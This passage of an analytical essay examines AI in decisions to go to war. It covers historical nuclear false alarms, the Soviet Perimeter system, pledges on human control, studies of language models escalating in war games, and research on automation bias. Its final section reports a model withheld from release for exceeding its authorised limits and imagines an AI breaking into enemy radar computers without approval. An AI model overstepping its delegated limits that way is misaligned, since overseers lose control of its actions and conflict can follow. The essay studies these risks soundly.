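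Such programs could help establish that an object is a missile, but Agahi points out that judging whether a launch is a threat also takes political and military context. In January 1995, Russian radars detected a rocket rising off Norway, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. The rocket carried instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about it weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. A better classifier would have confirmed the launch sooner, but it would still have lacked the information in Norway's notice.

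### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Within minutes officers had checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no attack. Data from a simulated attack had got into the live warning system. The air force later built a separate site for such tests.

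Early on 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines, then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing in ways that didn't fit a real attack, other command posts saw different numbers, and the sensors showed nothing. The fault returned three days later. Engineers traced it to a 46-cent chip in a communications computer. The computer constantly sent test messages reporting zero missiles, and the failing chip had changed some of the zeros to twos.

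Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow on 26 September 1983 when a new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. By his own later account, he telephoned his superiors and reported a malfunction. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, he distrusted a system that had been rushed into service, and the ground radars showed nothing. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Any launch would have had to go through other officers, so nobody can be sure that a different report from Petrov would have led to war.

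These cases give limited support to the claim that a human must stay in the chain, though people often cite them as proof. Officers stopped the two American alarms by comparing the screens with evidence that had not passed through the faulty equipment, which a program could also do, probably faster. The Soviet case is better evidence for human judgement, because Petrov relied on an idea of how a sensible enemy would begin a war, which nobody had programmed into the satellites. Even so, an officer with the same training might have reasoned that five missiles were the first of many. Because no alarm in history has ended in a launch, the three cases also can't show how often human judgement would fail.

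### What one alarm is worth

Suppose a real attack has a one in a million chance of happening on any given day. The warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. All three numbers are assumptions, and nobody could measure the first, since no country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles. The chance that an alarm is genuine is then

(0.000001 × 0.99) / (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.999999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0098,

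or about 1 per cent. The system sounds excellent, because it gives a false alarm only once in 27 years. But a real attack would come about once in 2,700 years, so there would be about a hundred false alarms for every true one.

Engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about one day in a million for an alarm to be as likely true as false. They would need to run the system for about three million days (over 8,000 years) without a false alarm to show with 95 per cent confidence that they had done so. Simulations would be quicker, but they cover only the failures that someone thought to include.

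A second sensor helps much more if its errors are independent of the first sensor's, as with the three agencies' programs. If a radar with the same error rates also signals an attack, the chance that the attack is real rises from 1 per cent to about 99 per cent, which is why the American military wants two kinds of evidence.

The answer also depends heavily on how likely leaders thought an attack was before the alarm. If they believe that an attack has a one in a thousand chance of coming today, a single alarm raises their estimate to about 91 per cent. That estimate may be right, but if they have misread a tense week and the true chance is still one in a million, the evidence supports only 1 per cent. Petrov's alarm came less than a month after Soviet pilots had shot down a South Korean airliner, when Soviet leaders were already worried about an American first strike. Better satellites would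 not have corrected a mistaken starting estimate, because that estimate comes from politics.

A one in 10,000 rate is also optimistic for raw alarms. In 1980 Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported that the American system had produced 147 alarms in eighteen months that officers had to evaluate as possible attacks, about one every four days. Officers dismissed nearly all of them without alerting the White House. An automatic launch system would need an equally reliable way to dismiss false alarms.

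### What is known about Perimeter

The Soviet Union came closest to building such a system. Perimeter, which people in the West often call the Dead Hand, went into service in 1985 so that Soviet forces could retaliate even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, made it public in 1993. Much of the detail comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on it.

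The best-established part of the system is a set of command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. Once launched, they fly over the country and broadcast orders to the missile silos, even if ordinary communication lines are gone. Their trigger is less certain. According to Yarynich, the leadership first had to switch the system on in a crisis. Sensors then checked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as flashes, radiation and tremors, and the system checked whether it could still reach the general staff. If there had been explosions and the general staff could not be reached, a few duty officers in a deep bunker gained the power to launch the command rockets.

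On this account, Perimeter was only partly automatic. The machine checked whether the conditions for delegating launch authority were met, but officers in the bunker still had to act. Yarynich said that the Soviet Union had considered and rejected a version without the officers. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty, and Dmitry Medvedev, a former president, alluded to it in a public quarrel with Donald Trump in 2025. Russia has not published how it works now, so any claim about whether it can launch without human approval is a guess.

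Yarynich thought Perimeter made war less likely. A Soviet leader who feared losing the power to retaliate would have been under pressure to launch as soon as a warning came. With Perimeter switched on, he could wait, because retaliation would follow if the warning turned out to be true. This is a good argument for a system that acts only after nuclear explosions, which are much harder to misidentify than a blip on a screen. It doesn't explain why the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, since an enemy can't be deterred by a system it doesn't know about.

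### The case for automated retaliation

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who both worked on nuclear strategy for institutions close to the American air force, argued in War on the Rocks that America needed a dead hand of its own. They reasoned that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles could leave the president too little time to receive a warning, understand it and give an order before he died, and that an enemy who believed this might be tempted to attack. Lowther and McGiffin considered other remedies, including a stronger ability to strike back after absorbing an attack and a policy of pre-emption, and thought the United States might need an AI system that detects an attack and directs the response according to decisions the president has already made.

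The proposal has a better claim to legitimacy than its nickname suggests. An elected president would choose the responses in advance, calmly and with advice, instead of in a few frightening minutes. An enemy could not gain an advantage by killing the president. Eisenhower chose the alternative of letting generals launch in the president's absence, which also takes the decision away from an elected person.

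Critics answered that the United States already has a way to retaliate without hurrying. It has fourteen submarines armed with nuclear missiles, several of them at sea at any time, and no enemy could expect to find them all. An attack might still kill everyone authorised to order a launch, but the government can reduce that danger with airborne command posts, more robust communications and a clear line of succession. Jack Shanahan, the general who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said in September 2019 that nuclear command was the one area where he would hesitate to bring in AI.

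The base-rate example gives another reason for doubt. If extra checks stopped 999 of every 1,000 false alarms from causing an automatic launch, the system would launch by mistake on one day in ten million, or once for every ten real attacks. To reduce the number of nuclear wars, it would have to deter more than one in ten of the attacks that would otherwise happen. If the enemy already expects a 90 per cent chance of retaliation, automation can raise that chance by at most 10 percentage points, and the increase would have to deter an enemy who was willing to attack despite the 90 per cent chance. A defender of automation could fairly reply that the existing chance might fall far below 90 per cent as missiles get faster. The argument then depends on how vulnerable the command system is, which outsiders cannot judge well because both sides keep that information secret.

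Automated retaliation also raises a moral problem that better engineering would not remove. Once the enemy's missiles have landed, the threat of retaliation has failed to deter, and carrying it out would kill millions of people who had no part in the decision to attack. A human president might hold back for that reason. Automation is attractive as a deterrent partly because it prevents anyone from deciding to spare those people.

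### Pledges about nuclear weapons

No government has publicly adopted Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, and several have made promises that appear to exclude it. In July 2022 France, Britain and the United States said in a joint paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warning that reaches the president as well as the order he gives. A false alarm like the one in 1979 occurs entirely at the warning stage.

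In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* quotes the White House's wording and reports that an official Chinese summary echoed it. China agreed to this after long resisting nuclear talks with Washington. But the promise covers only the decision. China could let a program analyse every satellite picture, estimate the probability of attack and recommend a launch without breaking its promise, as long as Xi gave the order.

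General Assembly resolution 80/23, adopted in December 2025, addresses the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications, and calls for people to keep control and oversight of systems that contain AI. Well over a hundred states voted for it, but the United States and Russia were among the few that voted against. Such resolutions are recommendations, so it would not have bound them even if they had voted for it.

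Nobody can easily check any of these promises. Inspectors can count silos and satellites can photograph submarines in port, but two command centres that look identical might run completely different software, and a state could change its software overnight. A government that let inspectors read the code would also show a rival how to deceive it. *AI and Nuclear Command*, a November 2026 feature in the Arms Control Association's magazine, calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards.

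A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is one possible model for such a safeguard. It required each country to notify the other at once if its warning systems detected unidentified objects, or signs of interference, that could create a risk of nuclear war. The duty is binding and specific, and it applies at the stage where false alarms begin. It works only if someone contacts the other country before acting. In 2000 the United States and Russia also agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow for sharing warning data, but they never brought it into operation.

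### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, which "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he also said the agreement meant nobody should launch a major military operation without human involvement. If he described it correctly, the agreement goes much further than the Lima statement, because it also covers conventional war.

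The Chinese account is more general. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026), citing the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua's Chinese text presents this as Xi's view, not a joint commitment, and its passage on AI mentions neither armed forces nor nuclear weapons. According to the same text, Trump named "super intelligence", his term for AI, as an area for cooperation, along with farm goods and energy.

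Xi had also used almost the same words two months earlier. In September, after Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was, Xi called at the White House for AI's development to be "always under human control", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). The November phrase is therefore weak evidence that China had accepted something new about war.

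American accounts of the meeting also differ in detail and emphasis. Soon after it, Bloomberg reported in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that the United States had not yet published its own account. According to 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*, Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought some minimal limits on AI would be good, but when a reporter asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions. On 20 November he announced "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) could find no content or date for them. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) still noted in the headline of *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

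Bessent was with Trump when the talks opened, so his account deserves some weight. But the pledge he described doesn't define "major" or "involved". "Major" might or might not include a cyber attack on a power grid or the sinking of one patrol boat. "Involved" might mean that a person approves each strike, or only that an official switched on an automated defence system six months before it fired. The Lima statement covers less, but both governments published consistent accounts of it.

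Vladimir Putin joined the two leaders later the same day, and the three issued a declaration. As described in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026), it has four points, none of them about AI. The leaders repeated Ronald Reagan's statement that nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and that Putin said nobody would have to comply. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, New START, had expired in February.

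The working-level talks may matter more than the slogans. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China confirmed in May that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI. Bessent said in September that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other, and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes its purpose as warning of threats related to AI. If officials extended the system to malfunctions in military systems, a government whose submarine had fired by mistake could use it to alert the other.

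### Weapons that choose their own targets

States have talked for longer about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving the strike. The main talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator of such a weapon may not know which target it will hit, or when and where. Remotely piloted drones don't count as autonomous if a person makes those choices, and a weapon can be autonomous without using AI.

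The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a new rule. At the December 2021 review conference, Russia, the United States and others blocked an attempt to start work on binding limits, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. The parties could agree only to reaffirm principles from 2019, including that people remain responsible for using these weapons.

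Support for a treaty has since grown. In October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution by 163 votes to five calling on states to negotiate an instrument. The committee votes by majority, so the five opponents could not block it, but its resolutions cannot oblige any state to sign a treaty.

The next review conference met in Geneva in November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. Some delegations would not accept a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument, so the parties compromised and agreed to "develop" one, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at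 UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites Swiss radio and television.

A group of government experts now has two years to draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, calls this a significant achievement and stresses that a binding treaty remains possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had wanted an immediate mandate to negotiate such a treaty, called it a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are reasonable. The experts had already agreed on elements of a possible text before the conference, but the states that objected to the word "negotiate" can object again in 2028.

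A treaty without the main military powers could still do some good. A group of willing states negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines outside the convention, and the ban made the weapon less acceptable even to some governments that never joined. Software is harder to ban this way because an update that outsiders can't see can switch a drone from requiring human approval to acting alone.

### Rules about advice on starting a war

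Erskine and Miller argue that rule-makers have concentrated on how states fight and largely missed AI's part in the decision to fight at all. The agreements mostly bear them out:

| Agreement | Taking part | What it covers | Force | Does it reach AI advice on starting a war? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement, 2022 | France, Britain, United States | Actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions | Political pledge | Yes, for nuclear use |
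| Lima statement, 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political pledge | No |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | UN General Assembly | AI in nuclear command, control and communications | Recommendation | Partly, for nuclear use |
| Shenzhen meeting, 2026 | United States, China | Major military actions, according to Bessent | Officials' accounts, with differing wording | Not if a person approves the action |
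| Geneva mandate, 2026 | 128 parties to the weapons convention | Weapons that select and attack targets | Two years of work, legal status open | No |

The president with the 87 per cent warning could order her first strike without breaching any of these standards, even if her country had accepted them all, because her weapons are conventional and a human picks the targets and gives the order. The strike might still break the UN Charter, but the Charter does not require her to test the program, ask how often it has been wrong or get a second opinion.

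Some wider standards do weaken Erskine and Miller's claim. The United States launched a political declaration on responsible military AI in 2023, which more than fifty states have endorsed. It applies to military AI in general, which American officials say includes systems that help defence leaders make decisions. It asks states to test their systems, train the people who use them and guard against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite reasons for doubt. A government that took the declaration seriously would apply it to a war-forecasting program. The declaration is voluntary, however, and sets no special standard for advice about starting a war. Binding laws on AI tend not to cover the subject at all. The European Union's AI Act, for example, exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

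Governments have already written one rule that covers advice, in the 2022 nuclear statement. They could extend its wording to conventional war by promising human involvement in all actions critical to informing a decision to use force. That promise would still leave open how much involvement is enough. An analyst who spends a morning comparing the program's forecast with intercepted messages is involved, and so is an officer who glances at the score and passes it on.

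## What experiments show about machine advice and human approval

The morning the analyst spends on comparison is useful only if she sometimes finds the program wrong. Researchers have put language models in charge of invented countries and observed their decisions. They have also given people a machine's suggestions and measured how often they resist them. Few studies have tested both together, so anyone asking what a leader would do with a model's advice has to combine the two sets of evidence.

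### The first war games

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight invented countries for fourteen simulated days. Each day every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to a nuclear strike, and another model described the consequences. The researchers gave violent actions far more points than posturing. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. Some began arms races, and in rare cases these ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

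That experiment could not show whether people would have done better. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts, who worked in teams through an imagined crisis between the United States and China. Models simulating these teams made many of the same choices as the experts. But they could be more aggressive, and their answers changed when the researchers changed the scenario. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. If the president had asked one of these models how her neighbour's cautious new leader would react to a warning, she might have got much the same answer as for a reckless leader.

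In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 to examine what the models choose to attack once a conflict is under way. Drinkall measured how often each model targeted civilian objects and objects with both civilian and military uses, and the average and maximum harm to civilians it accepted. All three models broke the legal rule against targeting civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. LLaMA chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The average casualty value of the strikes rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

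Drinkall tested unmodified public models and does not claim that a system adapted for an army would behave the same way. But his results suggest that a ministry choosing between two models is also choosing how much civilian harm to accept in its plans, even if its purchasing officers compare only price and speed.

### What the 95 per cent figure counts

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intended move and then chose its actual one. Both sides moved at once, picking from 30 options, described in words, that ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital.

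News reports said that the models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games*, for example, reported that the models used at least one tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games. But King's College London's headline, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies the same figure to threats.

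Both claims come from Payne's paper, which gives the figure of 95 per cent for two different counts. In 20 of the 21 games, both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which could mean no more than announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Also in 95 per cent of games, at least one side reached 450 or more on a hidden numerical scale. Payne calls this "tactical nuclear use" because 450 is the value of a limited nuclear strike. However, two of the options above 450, threatening to destroy major cities (850) and giving a final warning (950), don't involve firing anything. A side that threatened cities without using a nuclear weapon would therefore count as having used one, so the share of games with an actual nuclear explosion may be lower than 95 per cent.

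Counting by game also makes rare choices look common. The 21 games contained 329 turns, or about 31 choices per game when both sides are counted. If a model had only a 2 per cent chance of choosing nuclear use each time, and the choices were independent, the chance of at least one nuclear strike in a game would be

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47,

or nearly half. A president who consults a model once needs to know the rate per choice, while one who relies on it throughout a long crisis has more reason to care about the rate per game.

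Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level, but a game feature that simulates accidents raised its choice to the maximum.

The rules also favoured escalation. Each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. In one scenario, the models read that failing to act first meant certain destruction and that success required "decisive nuclear action". The game counted damage to armies but gave no points for keeping civilians alive.

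Two other results are harder to attribute to the rules. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. The most accommodating choice the models made was to return all forces to their starting positions, which they did in 6.9 per cent of cases. GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently when it had a deadline. In open-ended games it reached 450 or more 17 per cent of the time and lost every match against the other models. In games with a deadline it reached that level every time and won three-quarters of them. Payne acknowledges that the deadline may not explain the whole change, because the deadline games used different stories. Still, a ministry that tested GPT-5.2 only without a deadline would have learned very little about how it would advise a president who had eight minutes to decide.

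### Asking the same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a later study, avoids some of these problems by having no winner. Its 151 scenarios cover nuclear crises, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the wording and the country making the decision, and gave every version to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models could choose no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack.

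Nuclear use made up less than 2 per cent of each model's answers, and none of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Nuclear threats were much more common, and threats and use together made up between 8 and 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. These figures are less alarming than Payne's, probably in large part because this experiment asked for one decision at a time and gave the models nothing to win.

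The most worrying result for a user is that the advice often changed when the same prompt was repeated. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. On 24 per cent it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and for DeepSeek's model that share was 42 per cent. If two aides type the president's question into the same program, one may be advised to threaten nuclear war and the other to send a diplomat, though neither has made a mistake.

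Engineers could reduce this variation by lowering the setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses its words, which the researchers left high. The president would then get the same answer every time, but the answer would be no better justified. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models in the crisis scenarios, and it also chose to use nuclear weapons most often.

The models' answers also depended on which country was asking. In otherwise identical situations, they chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time for North Korea and about 10 per cent of the time for the United States. This difference may reflect the countries' nuclear doctrines, which an adviser should know, rather than bias. Telling the models that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a nuclear strike as a possible response had a smaller effect, at most about 8 percentage points.

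Jensen and colleagues did not have human experts answer the same questions, so nobody can say whether 43 per cent agreement is worse than a general would manage. Several of the researchers work for Scale AI, the company the Pentagon hired to build Thunderforge. They have published the scenarios and answers, so others can check the work.

### What a game without stakes can show

Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that it is a mistake to treat such experiments as war games. Armies use war games to study how people judge and argue under pressure, but a game between two models yields information only about models. They also suggest that the models escalate because of the texts they learned from. The published literature on nuclear strategy is full of threats and resolve and contains much less about ending a war or tolerating defeat, and governments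 publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on being believed. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody outside the companies can check what the models learned from which texts.

The lack of real stakes in an exercise matters less for a model than for a person. A general who is careless in an exercise may be careful when her own city is in danger, but a model has no such personal stake and produces its answers by the same process in an exercise and in a war. Its inputs would differ, however. In a real crisis it would have thousands of secret reports, instructions written by the ministry and the chance to ask for more information. In an exercise, it might also respond to signs that it was being tested.

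Games are good at exposing unstable advice. If a deadline, a country's name or a second attempt changes the advice in a game, a ministry has reason to expect the same in a crisis until tests show otherwise. Games cannot show how likely a model is to recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis, or whether a president would follow the recommendation. The second question is more urgent because governments mostly want advice from models. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that nobody was giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but that models were already advising human strategists.

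### Evidence in favour of machine advice

Payne's games also include an example of good advice. When told that an enemy nuclear strike was imminent, Claude noted that confidence in the intelligence was only moderate and that acting on it could cause the war it was meant to prevent. Claude began by returning its forces to their starting positions. Its reasoning was close to Petrov's in 1983, and an adviser that raised these points in a crisis would be useful.

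The strongest evidence for machine advice comes from forecasting tournaments, where predictions are scored against what happens. In the summer of 2025 an AI system from the British company Mantic finished eighth in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest in which hundreds of people estimate the probability of events in politics, economics and other fields. In 2026 an AI system won the cup for the first time.

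The scoring makes this hard to achieve by bluffing. Leaving aside some adjustments, a forecaster's score on a question is

100 × (ln p − the average of ln q),

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened and q is the probability each rival gave to it. Suppose a program says there is an 87 per cent chance of an election being postponed and everyone else says 60. If the election is postponed, the program gains about 37 points. If it goes ahead, the program loses about 112. On average it would gain 18 points per question if 87 per cent were the true chance, but lose 23 if the others were right. A program that is habitually overconfident will therefore fall down the table over dozens of questions.

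A win in one season may be partly luck, especially if many AI systems entered. But it is no longer reasonable to reject machine forecasts of political events on the ground that only people understand politics. A president who ignores a forecaster with a better record than her own staff is risking other people's lives.

The tournament record is still hard to apply to the decision to strike first. Tournament organisers choose questions that will have a clear answer within weeks or months, and forecasters' probabilities rarely affect the outcome. The president must compare a forecast for each of her options, and she can observe the result of only the one she chooses. A ministry could build a more relevant record by having the program forecast smaller events in the same dispute, such as whether the neighbour will extend a military exercise or recall its ambassador, and scoring those forecasts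 for years before any crisis.

### How people respond to a machine's suggestion

A good forecaster is most useful to a leader who can tell when to trust it. In 2024 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment on automation bias with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Japan. Participants first identified aircraft as friendly or hostile on their own. Some then received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. The researchers also varied whether they described the adviser as highly tested and competent.

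People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its suggestions. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. This could be a problem for governments, because a short training course may move an official from the first group into the second. However, the participants were members of the public, and a trained radar operator might resist a bad suggestion more often.

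Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested a harsher case the same year. Volunteers in a simulated drone mission briefly saw pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then had to classify an unmarked picture and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them. Its opinions were random, and the researchers had told the volunteers that it could be wrong. When it disagreed, people changed their minds in more than half the cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50. The researchers designed the task to leave people unsure of what they had seen, as the president is unsure of what her photographs of fuel trucks show.

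Professional officers may be more sceptical. Paul Lushenko, an American army officer and scholar, surveyed officers at the country's war colleges, who are likely to advise on such decisions later in their careers. He described imaginary AI systems for high-level deliberations about war, varying their features at random. The officers' trust depended on a combination of technical features, expected effectiveness and outside oversight. This is reassuring about their attitudes, but the survey did not put them under the pressure of a real crisis, when officers who say they want oversight may still defer to a score.

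Advice can also persuade. In June 2026 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford reported that AI systems had out-persuaded champion debaters. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations show that people acted on what they had heard, which a change of opinion in a survey would not show. But giving to charity is very different from ordering an air strike, and the report is a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed.

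In a large study published in *Science* in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI models persuaded people mainly by supplying a lot of factual-sounding information, and that the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. These findings suggest how machine advice could mislead a president deciding whether to use force. A briefing with thirty specific claims may convince her more than one with three, although she has less chance of checking them. If officials rate a model's briefings and engineers train it on those ratings, it could become more convincing without becoming more reliable, even if nobody intends that.

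### Testing whether approval does anything

These findings suggest a way to measure what human approval adds. Suppose a program makes 100 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. One officer approves 95 per cent of the sound recommendations and 90 per cent of the wrong ones. On average, he lets through 85.5 sound ones and 9 wrong ones, so 9.5 per cent of what he approves is wrong, compared with 10 per cent without his review. A second officer approves 90 per cent of the sound recommendations and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. She lets through 81 sound ones and 3 wrong ones on average, so 3.6 per cent of what she approves is wrong.

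Both officers are humans in the loop and would satisfy a rule that a person must approve every strike. The first officer refuses some recommendations, so an inspector who counted only refusals might consider that officer independent. But only the second officer's refusals depend on whether the program is right.

A ministry could find out which kind of officer it has by planting known errors in exercises. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, by inserting pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images. The method works for recognising a ship or checking a date, because the testers know the right answer. It works less well for the decision to go to war, because experts disagree about what the right answer would have been. Testers could still plant factual errors in the briefing and see whether anyone catches them before the argument about values begins.

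A decision is human only if the person making it could have refused for reasons of her own, for example because she thinks the plan would kill too many foreign civilians even if every fact in it is correct. Better accuracy alone would not make the decision human, because a second program might catch as many errors as the second officer.

### What approval requires

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) write in *Beyond Killer Robots* that a person who is formally in the loop must also be able to understand what the system is doing, follow it as it happens, step in when something goes wrong and answer for the result. The experiments help turn these conditions into requirements that a government could check.

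The simplest requirement for real review is time. If ten officers working twelve-hour shifts approve 1,000 targets a day, each target gets about seven minutes. If the program produces targets ten times faster and the ministry hires nobody, each gets about 43 seconds. A commander can therefore end real review without changing any rules, by letting the number of recommendations grow. A minimum time per decision would prevent this, but it would sacrifice some of the speed that made the program attractive, and an incoming missile attack may not leave enough time to meet it.

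Extra time helps an officer little if she has nothing to check the program's advice against. In 1979 and 1980 American officers stopped false alarms because they could call the radar stations directly. If an officer's only screen shows the program's summary, she can only reread it. She needs at least one source that has not passed through the program. She should also record her own estimate before seeing the machine's, because if she sees its 87 per cent first, she may never form one. Researchers could detect deference to the machine in the automation bias experiments because participants had first made their own judgements.

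She also has to know enough about the neighbour's army to notice when a forecast is odd, and enough about the program to know where it tends to fail. Exercises in which the program is sometimes wrong would teach her about its failures better than lectures would, and Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a little instruction can do harm. Analysts' ability to judge the army for themselves may fade slowly, because those who spend years checking a machine's estimates get less practice in making their own.

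An officer may have all of this and still be unable to refuse. If she rejects a true warning and the air force is destroyed, she will be blamed, but if she approves a false one, she can say that she followed the system. This gives an ambitious officer a reason to approve. A ministry could weaken that incentive by protecting people who refuse in good faith, requiring written reasons for approvals as well as refusals, and making sure that nothing happens if she does not respond. It also has to keep another plan ready, because a president whose staff can no longer produce a plan without the program has no real option to refuse.

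Holding the approver responsible afterwards gives her a reason to use her time and skill, but it is fair only if the other conditions hold. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they barely controlled fails, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. A duty officer who has 43 seconds and one screen to make a decision is in that position, and punishing her would protect the officials who designed her job.

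The president fails most of these tests because she has only eight minutes, no independent source and an officer who cannot explain the score. If she orders a strike, the decision is legally hers, and voters can hold her to account. But if she would have ordered whatever the screen recommended, the people who set the program's threshold had more influence on the outcome than she did. Parliament could move the human judgement earlier, to the choice of threshold and permitted options, when there is time for argument. Or it could forbid a first strike based on a warning that nobody can check. She could still get the aircraft into the air and make the telephone call.

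### Systems that exceed their instructions

All of this assumes that the system does only what the person approved. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

A system that ignores its limits uses a power that nobody delegated to it, which is a different failure from giving bad advice. Suppose the president approves a program's request to listen to the neighbour's radar signals. The program then breaks into the radar's computers because it can collect more information there. The neighbour discovers the intrusion and takes it for the start of an attack. The president had plenty of time and good advice when approving the listening, but nobody approved the break-in.

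Even a small failure rate matters when a system does a great deal of work. If it stays within its limits in 99.9 per cent of tasks, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one breach in 1,000 tasks is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Most breaches might be trivial, such as opening a file the task did not require. But in a confrontation between nuclear powers, the other side sees only the action and may not believe it was unauthorised.

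The case is limited as evidence, because the report describes tests inside a company and does not let readers judge how serious the breaches were. The case does show that testing can find such a problem before release, and that a company may accept a commercial loss because of it. A defence ministry under pressure from a rival might decide differently, and would probably do so in secret. The ministry could rely less on the model's obedience by limiting what the model can access. A program with no connection to any weapon or outside network can still give terrible advice, but a person has to carry it out.

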